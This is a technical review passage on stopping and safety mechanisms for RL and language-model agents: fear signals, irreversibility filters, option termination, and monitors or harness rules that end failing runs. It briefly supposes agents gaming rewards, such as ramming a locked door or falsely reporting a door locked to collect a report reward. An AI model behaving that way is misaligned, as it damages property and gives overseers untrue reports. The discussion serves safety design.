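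In one test, the agent got more reward the higher it stood on a hill but died if it went over the edge. An ordinary agent quickly learned to stop in time but later kept falling off again. All the agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In a pole-balancing task, ordinary agents typically failed 4,000 to 5,000 times, while the more successful fearful agents failed a few hundred times. The warning had to come early, because agents whose fear rose only in the last five steps before failure could no longer save the pole.

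Even a few hundred failures are far too many if each one destroys a robot. The method is better suited to simulators, or to settings where failures do damage but are survivable. It also needs a reliable way to recognise a catastrophe. Lipton and colleagues warn that it may fail where a single action can be fatal from any state. Fear also does not always make an agent safer. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the fearful agents scored more points but died about as often as the others.

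### Filtering out actions with no way back

A recoverability filter blocks an action if the agent probably couldn't return from the resulting state. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), the agent learns a second policy for getting back to its starting point. Before each action, the system checks the second policy's estimated value for that action. If the value is too low, the system cancels the action and the second policy returns the agent to the start. The estimate comes from experience, so it is least reliable in the unfamiliar states that earn a novelty reward. Rifel (2025), in *Empowerment-Guided Safety for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, proposes penalising actions that leave the agent with little control over its future, but gives only anticipated results.

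For language-model agents, the harness can run the filter. In *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a person lists in advance how each tool call could be reversed and how completely. The system looks for a sequence of calls that would undo the proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step, and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8 out of 1. If cancelling a booking would undo everything except a fee, and the fee counted as a 10% loss, the booking would score 0.9 and go ahead.

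Six models were tested with and without the filter on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The filter raised average task scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four weaker models improved on the airline tasks, but the model with the best unfiltered airline score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 on those tasks and from 0.38 to 0.17 in the shop, possibly because customers often ask for things that can't be undone. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the filter prevented.

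Asking a person to approve an action is less restrictive than blocking it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, from those that only read data to those that nobody can undo, such as sending information to outsiders. Its filter requests approval unless the call changes nothing or the agent can restore the earlier state exactly. On 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks, it would have made 1,904 requests, about 1.6 per run. An agent with a novelty reward would probably trigger more, because it would try more unfamiliar actions.

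The classes themselves are uncertain. A reviewer, one of the two authors, rated 148 tools with AI help and agreed with the draft class for only 75, usually judging the others harder to undo. In tests of actual recovery, restoring a saved copy erased another person's work if that person had edited the file after the agent. Merging the two versions kept both sets of changes if they were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision. A filter that counts every backed-up file as recoverable would miss this risk, whether the agent changed the file out of curiosity or because it kept trying instead of giving up.

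## Letting an agent abandon one sub-task for another

Several RL methods let an agent learn when to drop one option for another. A delivery robot queuing for a crowded lift, for example, could learn when to give up and take the ramp. A filter on irreversible actions wouldn't stop the robot from queuing all morning, because waiting does no permanent damage.

### What an option contains

An option has three parts. For "take the lift to the third floor", they are:

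1. The starting states, where the agent may begin the option, such as the lift doors on the ground floor.
2. The sub-policy, which chooses the individual actions, such as calling the lift and rolling in.
3. The termination function β, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state. It might be 1 on the third floor, 0 in a moving lift, and somewhere in between in the queue.

A higher-level policy picks an option, the option's sub-policy acts until the option ends, and the higher-level policy picks again. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, notes that an option's termination function can be as simple as stopping after a fixed number of steps. But to set that number, a designer has to know in advance how long the agent should spend on each sub-task. This robot has to know the value of the ramp in particular, whereas the marginal value rule requires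 only the average reward available elsewhere.

### How option-critic learns to switch

Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, showed how an agent can learn its sub-policies and termination functions together from the task reward. The designer specifies only the number of options. The system estimates two values in each state: Q, the value of continuing the current option, and V, the value of letting the higher-level policy choose afresh. When the agent arrives in a state, its expected return is

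(1 − β) × Q + β × V

Suppose continuing with the lift is worth 4.8 and choosing again is worth 5.0. The expected return is 4.82 if β is 0.1 and 4.98 if β is 0.9, so training raises β. In general, training moves β in the direction of V − Q, so an option becomes more likely to end wherever another choice is worth more.

Bacon and colleagues tested this in FourRooms, a small grid of four rooms joined by doorways. After 1,000 episodes, they moved the goal to a random place in one room. The option-critic agents recovered faster than two kinds of agent without options. Their options tended to end near doorways, although the researchers had not programmed them to.

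### Why options collapse to single steps

If the higher-level policy always picks the best option, V is the value of that option. Q can equal V but never exceed it, because the current option is one of the candidates. Training can therefore only raise β or leave it unchanged. Bacon and colleagues noticed that their options got shorter over time, and explained that an agent can solve any such task by choosing one action at a time. The task reward gives the agent no reason to commit to anything longer.

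Choosing a sub-task again at every step does no harm if the value estimates are exact and choosing takes no time or computation. If the estimates are noisy, the lift may look better at one moment and the ramp at the next, so the robot could go back and forth between them without getting upstairs.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, countered the collapse by charging the agent a *deliberation cost*, η, each time an option ends. An option that always ends after one step costs η per step. With γ = 0.99, an option that continues with probability 0.9 costs only about 0.11η per step. The cost also changes how the termination function learns. Training now raises β only if

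Q − V + η < 0

Suppose the lift is worth 4.8, the best alternative is the ramp at 5.0, and the deliberation cost is 0.5. Because 4.8 − 5.0 + 0.5 = 0.3 is positive, training lowers β and the agent learns to continue with the lift. If the queue grows and the lift's value drops to 4.3, the sum is −0.2 and the agent learns to switch. The tipping point is 4.5, so the deliberation cost makes the agent over-persist with options up to 0.5 worse than the best alternative.

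Without a deliberation cost, the termination probability quickly rose to 100% in the Atari games that Harb and colleagues tried. With a cost, options lasted much longer. Options ended mostly at intersections in *Amidar*, where the player covers a grid of paths while avoiding enemies. In one version of the method, a cost of 0.02 raised the score from 512 to 880 in *Amidar* and from 2,625 to 20,100 in *Hero*. Raising the cost to 0.03 lowered the score in all four games. In another version, which also counted future switching costs, scores rose and fell irregularly as the cost increased.

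The right cost depends on the size of the rewards. If a designer multiplied every reward by ten, the lift would be worth 48 and the ramp 50, so a cost of 0.5 would no longer keep the robot in the queue. Klissarov, Bacon and colleagues ran into this problem with simulated walking robots, whose returns differed between tasks and changed during training (*Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks*, 2017). They suggested having the agent learn the cost.

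*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Shen and Henderson, 2026) applied the same method inside gpt-oss-20b, a language model that contains many sub-networks called experts and uses a few of them for each token. Each option was a set of experts that a layer could use. On mathematics problems, the original model needed a new set on 58.6% of tokens and answered 71.5% correctly. The table shows the results with a deliberation cost when each set held 16 of a layer's 32 experts.

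| Deliberation cost | Tokens with a switch | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.1% | 64.0% |
| 0.03 | 1.3% | 58.5% |
| 0.04 | 1.2% | 55.0% |

Halving the number of available experts probably caused some of the loss in accuracy. But accuracy also fell with each increase in the penalty, on this test and two others. These options determine which parts of the model must be in memory, so the experiment doesn't show a language-model agent changing tasks.

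*The Termination Critic* (2019) takes a different approach to the collapse, learning where options should end from how predictable their outcomes are rather than from the reward.

### The case against learned termination

Liu and Jing (2026) argue in *When Do Options Help?* that a termination function trained only to maximise task reward is either redundant or able to block exploration. They analyse the rule this training leads towards, which is to continue an option only if Q is greater than V.

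The rule is redundant when the higher-level policy and the termination function use the same values. Q can't exceed V, so the option ends at every step. If the current option is still the best, the higher-level policy picks it again. The agent behaves exactly like one that has no termination function and chooses an option at every step.

The rule can block exploration when the two use different values. Suppose the higher-level policy adds a bonus to options it is unsure about, while the termination function looks only at average rewards so far. The ramp pays 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, and the lift always pays 0.5. There are two ways to use each, and the robot starts by trying each way once:

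1. There is a 1 in 16 chance that both attempts at the ramp pay 0. The ramp's estimated value is then 0, and the lift's is 0.5.
2. As the robot keeps using the lift, the bonus for the uncertain ramp grows until the higher-level policy would choose the ramp.
3. The termination function compares 0.5 with 0 and continues with the lift.
4. The robot never tries the ramp again, so it can't correct the estimate. It loses an average of 0.25 per step forever.

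Over a million steps, the expected loss is at least about 15,600, even though the bad start is rare. For an agent that chooses again at every step, the expected loss is at most about 890. Liu and Jing also give an example in which the same rule helps, because the current option is already the best and exploring would only reduce reward. Interrupting an option whenever another choice is worth more improves an agent's behaviour, according to an older theorem that assumes exact values and a fixed higher-level policy.

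To test the argument, Liu and Jing returned to FourRooms and compared learned termination with forced termination at every step, in five versions of the grid with different amounts of random movement. They also investigated why agents with more options did better. With the original settings, a sub-policy multiplied small differences in estimated value by 250, so it could lock onto the first action that looked good. A typical option had locked onto a wrong action in roughly half to three-fifths of the states.

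In the second experiment, they trained agents for 500 episodes and then made two copies of each. One copy carried on as before, and the other took a random action 10% of the time within its options. They tested both copies without those random actions. The table's second column gives the effect of learned termination on the number of steps during late training, where a negative figure means that learned termination made the agent faster. The last two columns give the average number of steps to the goal in the second experiment.

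| Options | Effect of learned termination | Steps without added exploration | Steps with added exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 306.7 | 55.4 |
| 2 | −23.8% to −11.6% | 152.9 | 67.2 |
| 4 | −0.9% to +5.0% | 79.1 | 69.3 |
| 8 | +11.1% to +37.0% | 56.4 | 60.4 |

Learned termination helped when the agent had two options and hurt when it had eight. Restoring exploration had a much larger effect, and a single option was then enough. The extra options had mostly compensated for broken sub-policies. In one version of the grid, the chance that every option was stuck on a wrong action in the same state fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, although the individual options got no better.

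Learned termination produced the gain with two options consistently across all five versions, but that gain was measured during training, when agents were still choosing some options at random. A termination function that blocks such choices can improve the score without improving what the agent has learned. In a separate comparison, Liu and Jing froze the agents and calculated their performance exactly, with a penalty of 1 for every step. They found no reliable difference between learned and forced termination for any number of options.

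The critique has a limited scope. The proof that exploration is blocked applies to a simplified agent with an uncertainty bonus, while the tested agents explored by picking random options. In two continuous versions of FourRooms with neural networks, learned termination did not consistently help or hurt. The theory also covers only termination functions trained on the task reward. Liu and Jing call deliberation costs a stopgap, but leave open whether these costs, or termination based on predictability, can be shown to help.

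### Learning the switching cost

Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, take up the suggestion of a learned cost. Their system can't learn it by maximising reward, because the cost only ever subtracts from the total and the best cost would always be zero. They train it to match a separate target:

switching cost = max(0, value of current option − value of best other option)

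If the lift is worth 5.0 and the ramp 4.8, the penalty for leaving the lift is 0.2. If the values are swapped, the penalty is zero and the agent learns to switch, whereas a fixed penalty of 0.5 would have kept it in the queue. The learned penalty also scales with the rewards, so the designer doesn't have to adjust it for each task.

Ammoura and colleagues trained agents with four options in FourRooms, using ten runs per method.

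| Switching cost | Average steps to goal | Average steps per option |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| Fixed at 0.005 | 33.0 | 1.7 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 30.2 | 2.3 |
| Falls as an option lasts longer | 68.7 | 27.3 |
| Learned | 19.1 | 3.0 |

The agents that persisted longest took by far the most steps. The learned cost also did well in Pinball, a simulation in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles. After 250 episodes, the researchers moved the goal. Over the next ten episodes, agents with the learned cost reached it 52% of the time, compared with 18% for a fixed cost and 15% for the cost that depends on duration. The results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 27 to 38 percentage points. When the researchers changed the obstacles instead, the success rates were 100% for the learned cost, 87% for the fixed cost and 74% for the cost that depends on duration.

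These results don't yet answer the critique. The learned cost changes the training objective, so the proof of redundancy doesn't apply directly. But if the values are exact and the higher-level policy always picks the best option, the new rule continues an option only while it is the best, so an agent that chose afresh at every step would pick the same one. The rule makes a difference when estimates are noisy or the higher-level policy sometimes picks at random, because it then keeps the current option from being replaced. That could steady the agent, but it could also block exploration as Liu and Jing describe.

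The experiments can't separate these effects, because they didn't include an agent that had to choose an option again at every step, or add exploration within the options. In FourRooms, the settings multiplied differences in value by 25, so sub-policies could still have got stuck on bad actions, though less readily than in the original. A fair test would add both controls and compare agents that have two options with agents that have eight.

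### Switching is different from stopping

Suppose the robot finds the mail room locked and nobody inside. Trying again by the lift, the ramp or the stairs is worth 0.02, 0.01 and 0 respectively. Option-critic compares these values only with one another, so when one option ends, the robot starts another. In Harb and colleagues' procedure, this continues until the episode ends. A penalty of 0.5 for switching would make the robot stay with whichever useless route it was already trying.

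These methods can therefore stop an agent from persisting with one approach, but they can't make it give up the task. The designer has to add a "stop and report" option that can start in any state. This option's sub-policy puts the robot in a safe position and tells a person what the robot tried and what is in the way. When the option ends, the whole run ends, and the higher-level policy doesn't choose again.

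Language-model agents need a similar way to abandon a sub-task, although a tool or the harness may provide it instead of an option. The agent still has to correctly estimate the value of stopping, or it will ignore this choice or use it too often.

### What stopping should be worth

Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, work out the simplest case for language models that solve mathematics problems. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and stopping early earns a fixed reward r. If the model stops with probability q, its expected reward is

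q × r + (1 − q) × value of continuing

This is a straight line in q, so the best choice is either always to stop or always to continue, depending on which is worth more. With these rewards and no discounting, the value of continuing without stopping later is the chance of a correct answer. If r = 0.3, the model should stop when that chance falls below 30%. Stopping is never better than continuing if r = 0, and if r = 1 it is never worse, even when the model is almost certain to succeed.

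A small trained network estimated the chance of success from the model's internal state after each token. On competition problems, the model Phi-3 normally got 16% right. When the system stopped it on 90% of the problems, 64% of its remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point. But those correct answers covered only 6.4% of all the problems, down from 16%, so most of the correct answers were lost. By the formula above, this much stopping beats never stopping only if each stop is worth more than about 0.11.

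For the delivery robot, failure and effort matter too. It should continue if

p × S − (1 − p) × F − C > R

where p is the chance of success, S the value of a delivery, F the harm of failing without telling anyone, C the cost of the remaining effort, and R the value of a report. With S = 1, F = 0.2, C = 0.1 and R = 0.3, the robot should continue if its chance of success is above 50%.

The formula doesn't prevent the robot from succeeding by unacceptable means. If the robot has a 90% chance of getting in by ramming the door, and the task reward ignores the damage, continuing is worth 0.78, so it will ram the door. The designer has to penalise the damage or block the action. If the robot's chance of success is then only 5%, continuing is worth −0.24 and it reports the locked door.

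### Why an agent might ignore the choice

A deliberation cost, which is a penalty for switching options, can keep an agent from stopping even when stopping is worth more than continuing. Suppose every route is worth 0.02, a report is worth 0.3 and the penalty is 0.5. The sum that controls termination is 0.02 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.22, which is positive, so the agent continues with its current option. The simplest solution is to remove the penalty for switching to "stop and report".

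A novelty reward that never fades can outweigh making a report or finishing the job, so an agent should base its decision to stop only on an estimate of the task reward.

The agent might also learn too low a value for reporting, for instance because nobody answered its first few messages. If the termination function then blocked further attempts, the agent would never learn that reporting usually works. A designer can avoid this by setting the value of a report directly instead of making the agent learn it.

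### Why an agent might stop too often

Discounting can make an agent give up on a task it is certain to complete. In the building with ten junctions, a robot that always turns correctly values the first junction at about 0.39. If an immediate report is worth 0.4, the robot will stop there, even though it would have delivered the mail every time. The designer can lower the reward for reporting on long tasks, or leave the reward for success undiscounted and add an explicit penalty for time.

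The problem is worse early in training. An untrained robot reaches the mail room once in 1,024 attempts, so almost any reward for stopping exceeds the expected reward for trying. If the robot stops every time, it never learns the route. Davidov and colleagues avoid this by letting an already trained model finish its answers and using the results to learn when stopping would have been right. A designer could likewise introduce "stop and report" only after the agent can do the task.

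An agent may also stop just before it would have learned something useful. Suppose success is worth 1, a report is worth 0.3, and the robot can try the door handle without penalty. Trying it is equally likely to reveal a 50% chance of success or no chance at all. The overall chance of success is 25%, so a robot following a simple threshold stops. If it tries the handle and then decides, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4, which is better than reporting at once. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge that their rule can stop an attempt that would have recovered.

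They also point out that a fixed reward for stopping doesn't depend on how far the work has got. A robot that stops between the lift doors causes a problem that it wouldn't cause by stopping in the lobby. The reward for a report should depend on the state in which the robot leaves the job and on whether the report is true. If every report earned 0.3, the robot could collect the reward by reporting that an open door was locked.

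## Getting a language-model agent to stop

A robot outside a locked mail room should stop trying and report the problem once its chance of getting in is too low. A language-model agent faces the same choice when a search returns nothing relevant or a test fails again. It could calculate when to stop if it knew its chance of success, but it usually has to estimate that chance from the failures. In that case, a designer can train the agent to judge when to stop, add a monitor, or have the harness end the attempt.

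### When another attempt is worth its cost

An agent should try again only if

p × V > c

where p is the chance that the next attempt succeeds, V is the value of success and c is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a tool is broken, in which case every call fails. If the tool works, each call succeeds half the time. Success is worth 1 and a call costs 0.05. After n failures in a row, Bayes' rule gives

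P(tool works) = 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

and the chance that the next call succeeds is half of that.

| Failures so far | Chance that the tool works | Chance that the next call succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 0.400 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.333 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.250 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.167 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.100 |
| 5 | 11% | 0.056 |
| 6 | 6% | 0.029 |

After five failures, another call has an expected gain of 0.056, which exceeds the penalty of 0.05 per call, so the agent should continue. After six, the expected gain falls to 0.029, so it should stop. An agent that follows this rule scores about 0.65 on average after penalties, compared with 0.35 for an agent that quits after one failure and 0.52 for one that makes up to twenty calls. The twenty-call agent succeeds slightly more often than the agent that follows the rule (80% of the time against 79%), but it wastes twenty calls whenever the tool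 is broken.

The right number of attempts depends heavily on the assumptions. If half of all tools were broken, the agent should stop after four failures. If only 1% were broken, it should stop after ten. If calls carried no penalty, it should never stop. If the agent gets 0.3 for stopping with an honest report, success adds only 0.7 more, and it should stop after five failures.

The agent only needs to look one call ahead here because every failure lowers the chance of success. It would need to look further ahead if a broken tool might recover, or if a failed attempt would teach the agent something useful.

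The rule ignores what the agent has already spent, which people often fail to do. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) describes research since the late 1970s on "escalation of commitment", the tendency to keep investing in a failing project because of what has already gone into it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no sign of this habit in gpt-oss-120B, although language models might have picked it up from human writing. Mentioning an earlier investment changed how often the model chose to continue by less than 2 percentage points in all twelve versions of the test, compared with about 35 points in people. However, the test scenarios stated outright that continuing had poor prospects, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to notice this for itself.

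An agent that estimates its prospects badly can make two kinds of error. A *false abort* ends a run that would have succeeded, and a *false continue* prolongs a run that will fail. Making an agent quicker to stop usually reduces false continues but increases false aborts.

### Teaching a model when it knows enough

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained small language models to decide when to stop gathering information. In their main task, one model questions a simulated patient, and the trained model decides after each answer whether there is enough information for a diagnosis. They built the training examples in four steps:

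1. A separate model attempts a diagnosis 50 times after each answer in a recorded conversation, which gives a success rate at every point.
2. If an answer raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, the conversation up to that answer becomes an example of when to stop.
3. GPT-4o replaces the last question with a less helpful one, so that the success rate stays below 30%. The altered conversation becomes an example of when to continue.
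4. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each decision, and the small model learns to produce both the explanation and the decision.

The two conversations in a pair differ only in the last question and answer, so the model can't tell them apart by length. A model trained on ordinary examples had learned to rely on length, and became more likely to stop as a conversation went on, whatever the patient said. After training on the pairs, the model tended to stop right after an informative answer. It also made better use of its questions than a rule that always stopped after the model's average number of questions. The advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which differed from the training cases. A version for mathematics problems reached higher accuracy with less text.

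Liu and colleagues tested how often the model made the right choice on 102 paired conversations. It was right 57% of the time before training and 66% afterwards, or 85% when trained on the pairs without explanations. They suspect that the version without explanations was overfitting to familiar cases. They don't report a false-abort rate, and these figures don't show how many good runs the method would cut short because they combine stopping too early with stopping too late.

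The bigger limitation for safety is that the method teaches a model to recognise when it knows enough, but not when further questions are hopeless. In the training data, a low success rate always means "continue". Liu and colleagues also left out of the medical tests any conversation in which the success rate never reached 10%. A model trained this way could go on questioning a patient who has no useful information to give. To teach it to give up, a designer would have to add examples in which more questions wouldn't help and the right decision is to refer the patient to someone else.

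### Asking the agent whether it can still finish

In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can predict their own failures. They recorded complete runs, then replayed them and asked the same model after each turn how much more of its budget it would need. The model could give a range or answer "impossible". Their stopping rule ends a run at the first "impossible". Because the runs had already finished, the researchers knew how each one ended without the rule.

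The experiments used box-pushing puzzles, question answering with a search tool, software repair and a warehouse simulation. The budget was a token count, except in the warehouse, where it covered money, time and storage space.

| Model | Tokens saved on failed runs | Failed runs stopped early | False aborts per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 58% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 56% | 2.8% |
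| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 55% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 38.8% | 46% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 37% | 2.2% |

The rule lowered overall success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. For an agent that succeeds half the time, a drop of 4.2 points means losing 8.4% of its successes.

The last column can look too favourable because it counts checks, not runs. A single "impossible" verdict ends the run, so a longer run has more chances to end wrongly. If each check had an independent 2% chance of a false abort, ten checks would end about 18% of the runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

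The savings were largest in the warehouse and in software repair, and close to zero in question answering, where runs were short. Models also tended to predict failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

"Impossible" here means impossible within the budget, so a run that would have succeeded with more tokens counts as a failure. That is reasonable if the budget is a real limit, but such a failure doesn't show that the task is hopeless.

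Lin and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to make these predictions for the puzzles. Showing it correct examples raised its accuracy at predicting success or failure from 25.5% to about 90%. RL without such examples failed, and the model either answered "impossible" every time or produced answers in an invalid format.

The reward helps to explain why the model gave up on everything. A correct "impossible" earned 0.2, while a range that contained the true cost earned up to 1.8, depending on how narrow it was. Half of the training cases were impossible, so always answering "impossible" earned 0.1 on average. Before training, the model's ranges contained the true cost only 10.5% of the time. Even if each range had been only half as wide as the true cost, always giving a range would have earned about 0.05. Always answering "impossible" therefore earned more on average until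 the model learned the harder task.

### Training a separate monitor

A designer can also leave the agent unchanged and have another model watch it. In *StopLoss*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to predict when a coding agent will fail. They used finished runs on 4,867 tasks as training data, and treated every excerpt from a run that eventually failed as an example of when to abort.

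The monitor first checks a run at step 5 and then every three steps. Five copies of the monitor each estimate the chance of failure from the step number and the agent's last three actions with their results. If the average estimate reaches a threshold, the run ends. Liang and colleagues set the threshold so that the monitor would stop at most 5% of a sample of successful runs.

They replayed runs by two agents on two sets of software-repair tasks, SWE-bench Verified and the costlier SWE-bench Pro.

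| Tasks and agent | Successful runs wrongly stopped | Failed runs stopped | Change in cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 of 306 (1.0%) | 6 of 119 (5.0%) | −4.5% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 326 | 0 of 99 | +0.2% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 of 144 (27.8%) | 30 of 69 (43.5%) | −24.2% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 107 (8.4%) | 21 of 106 (19.8%) | −30.6% |

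With GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro, the monitor stopped more runs that would have succeeded than runs that would have failed. The cost per solved task still fell by 24%, because the monitor avoided a lot of expensive work. This measure can improve even when the agent solves fewer tasks.

Liang and colleagues give a formula for when stopping pays. Let g be the share of running costs that early stopping avoids, m the cost of monitoring as a share of the same total, and r the share of successful runs lost. Then

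cost per solved task with monitoring / cost without = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r)

The cost falls only if g > m + r. For GPT-5.6 Luna on Pro, the monitor's savings, net of its own cost, had to exceed 27.8% of running costs, and they were about 45%.

The formula also shows why a better predictor can be worse value for money. When Claude Opus 5 monitored Claude Sonnet 4.6 on Verified, it caught 32% of the failures and wrongly stopped only 4% of the successes, but its fees raised the cost per solved task by 35%. A designer more worried about harmful persistence than about price might still prefer Opus 5 as the monitor.

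The monitor used the same threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna on both sets of tasks, but its false-abort rate rose from 1.0% on Verified to 27.8% on Pro. It distinguished failures from successes about equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs partly explain the increase. Successful runs took a median of 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, so the monitor had more chances to stop them by mistake on Pro.

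*Doomed from the Start* (2026) handles this accumulation by setting the thresholds for all of its checks together, so that the checks as a whole let a chosen share of successful runs continue to the end. A test on separate data then statistically guarantees that share. The method uses the agent's internal activations, the numbers its network computes as it processes text, so it needs access to the model itself, whereas StopLoss needs only the text of the run.

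### Recognising useless results without stopping

Better predictions help only if the agent acts on them. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that agents often keep using a tool after recognising that it is failing.

Their agents answered questions that required two facts, each from a different Wikipedia paragraph. For each question, an agent had at most eight actions in which to search a set of ten paragraphs, look up a keyword or finish with an answer. To simulate a broken tool, the researchers replaced its results with paragraphs from unrelated questions. In some runs the tool always failed, and in some it always worked. In others it recovered after one, two or three failures, or started failing at the third result. An agent therefore couldn't do well in every case by always leaving at once or by never leaving.

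The researchers tested seven agents, built on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Search-R1, a model trained to search. To find out how an agent judged a result, they copied the conversation, asked in the copy whether the latest result was useful or useless, and then discarded the copy so that the question couldn't influence what the agent did next.

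Every model whose judgements were recorded called the broken tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Most also recognised useful results. Four called a paragraph with a needed fact useful 77% to 98% of the time when they first found it, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 57% of the time. Search-R1 called most real results useless too.

The agents rarely acted on these judgements. After judging five results in a row useless, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered on its own on only 1 of 284 questions, Qwen3-8B on 1 of 292 and Qwen3-32B on 19 of 284. On the rest, they usually kept searching until they ran out of actions. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, but it still used up its actions on 29 of 65 such questions.

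Continuing would make sense if the agents expected it to pay off, so Zhang and colleagues also asked three of the smaller models to estimate their chances of success. At 595 points, Llama-3.1-8B rated its chances higher if it answered immediately than if it continued, but it answered at only 32 of them. Answering would often have been the better choice. After five useless results, the three models were right 15% to 17% of the time when made to answer, compared with at most 7% when left to continue.

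### Separating evidence from the clock

If an agent answers after five useless results, it may be responding to the results or only to the number of steps. Measuring whether agents stop more often after more failures can't distinguish these explanations, because failures and steps increase together. In a simulation using such a measure, an agent that always answered at the sixth action seemed to respond strongly to failures.

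Zhang and colleagues therefore compare runs at the same step:

Δ = P(answer, if every result so far was useless) − P(answer, if the latest result was useless but an earlier one was useful)

Suppose an agent has seen five results in each of two runs. In the first run, it judged all five useless. In the other, it judged the second result useful and the last three useless. An agent that stops by the clock or at a deadline is equally likely to answer in both runs, so Δ is zero. An agent that stops after five useless results in a row answers only in the first run, so Δ is positive.

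The four open-weight Qwen and Llama models had values between −0.02 and −0.11 when left alone. A negative value doesn't prove that an agent is stopping badly, because an agent that has already found something useful has a better reason to answer. A further analysis therefore separated out the effect of earlier useful results, and each additional useless result in a row still made the three smaller models 1 to 2 percentage points less likely to answer.

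### Telling the agent more

The agents may have kept going because they lacked some information, so the researchers added it to the prompt. First, they told the agents they could answer from memory. This changed little for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen3-8B stopped earlier, but without regard to the evidence. When the tool was going to recover after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before seeing any real result on 55% of questions.

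They then also told the models that they had eight actions, showed a countdown, and warned that an unanswered question would count as wrong. The three smaller models answered more often, but when the tool never worked, 51% to 79% of their answers came on the last possible action. When given sixteen actions, they typically answered on the sixteenth instead of the eighth. The models made about twice as many tool calls when the tool was broken, with no gain in success.

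Telling the agents in the prompt to answer from memory after five useless results in a row had limited effect. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B partly followed this rule (Δ = +0.09 and +0.08), while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B often answered early regardless of how they had judged the results. Showing the three smaller models a running count of useless results didn't make them stop based on it either.

The researchers also tried telling the models that each call would subtract 0.05 from their score and a correct answer would add 1, as in the broken-tool example. The smaller models still tended to answer at the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, but its timing didn't depend on how long the tool had been failing.

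The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over the six patterns of tool failure. In the last column, the harness enforces the stopping rule. The figures for Claude Haiku 4.5 come from 200 questions and the others from 300.

| Model | Unaided | Budget stated | Rule stated | Price stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2% | 32.8% | 20.6% | 32.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.3% | 31.2% | 26.7% | 31.7% | 32.8% |
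| Qwen3-8B | 44.8% | 46.4% | 43.9% | 45.8% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.9% | 58.1% | 52.6% | 57.5% | 57.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 51.8% | – | 56.1% | 66.3% | 61.1% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 did best when told the price, although part of its lead over the enforced rule may come from formatting fixes that its unaided and enforced runs didn't have. Stating the budget often worked about as well as enforcing the rule, and it worked much better for Qwen2.5-7B. A good score therefore doesn't show that an agent is responding to evidence. This may not matter if a designer only wants correct answers and calls are cheap. It matters more when each extra attempt can do damage, because an agent that stops only at its deadline will use every attempt it is allowed.

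Two other changes also gave mixed results. Given a working backup search tool, Qwen3-32B switched to it by the fourth action on 95% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B did so on only 17%. When the search tool was permanently broken, letting Qwen3-32B reason at length before each action raised the share of questions it answered from memory from 11% to 97%. But with this reasoning, it also answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions where the tool would have recovered after two failures.

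### Making the harness end the search

Zhang and colleagues then had the harness apply the rule. After each result, it asked the agent, in a copy of the conversation, to judge that result, and it counted useless results in a row. When the count reached five, the harness removed the search tools for the next turn and told the agent to give its final answer. A useful result reset the count, since it suggested the tool was working again.

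The researchers compare this to sequential testing, which the statistician Abraham Wald described in 1945. Observations accumulate until the evidence is strong enough for a decision. The broken-tool example works the same way. Each failure halves the odds that the tool works, so counting failures is equivalent to tracking the odds.

When the tool never worked, enforcing the rule raised success from 0% to 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 3% to 27% for Qwen3-32B, and from 40% to 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. Averaged over all six patterns of failure, success rose from 50.1% to 59.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the full 300 questions. For Claude Sonnet 5, it rose from 63.2% to 65.3% on 100 questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Doubling the number of actions didn't change when the agents answered.

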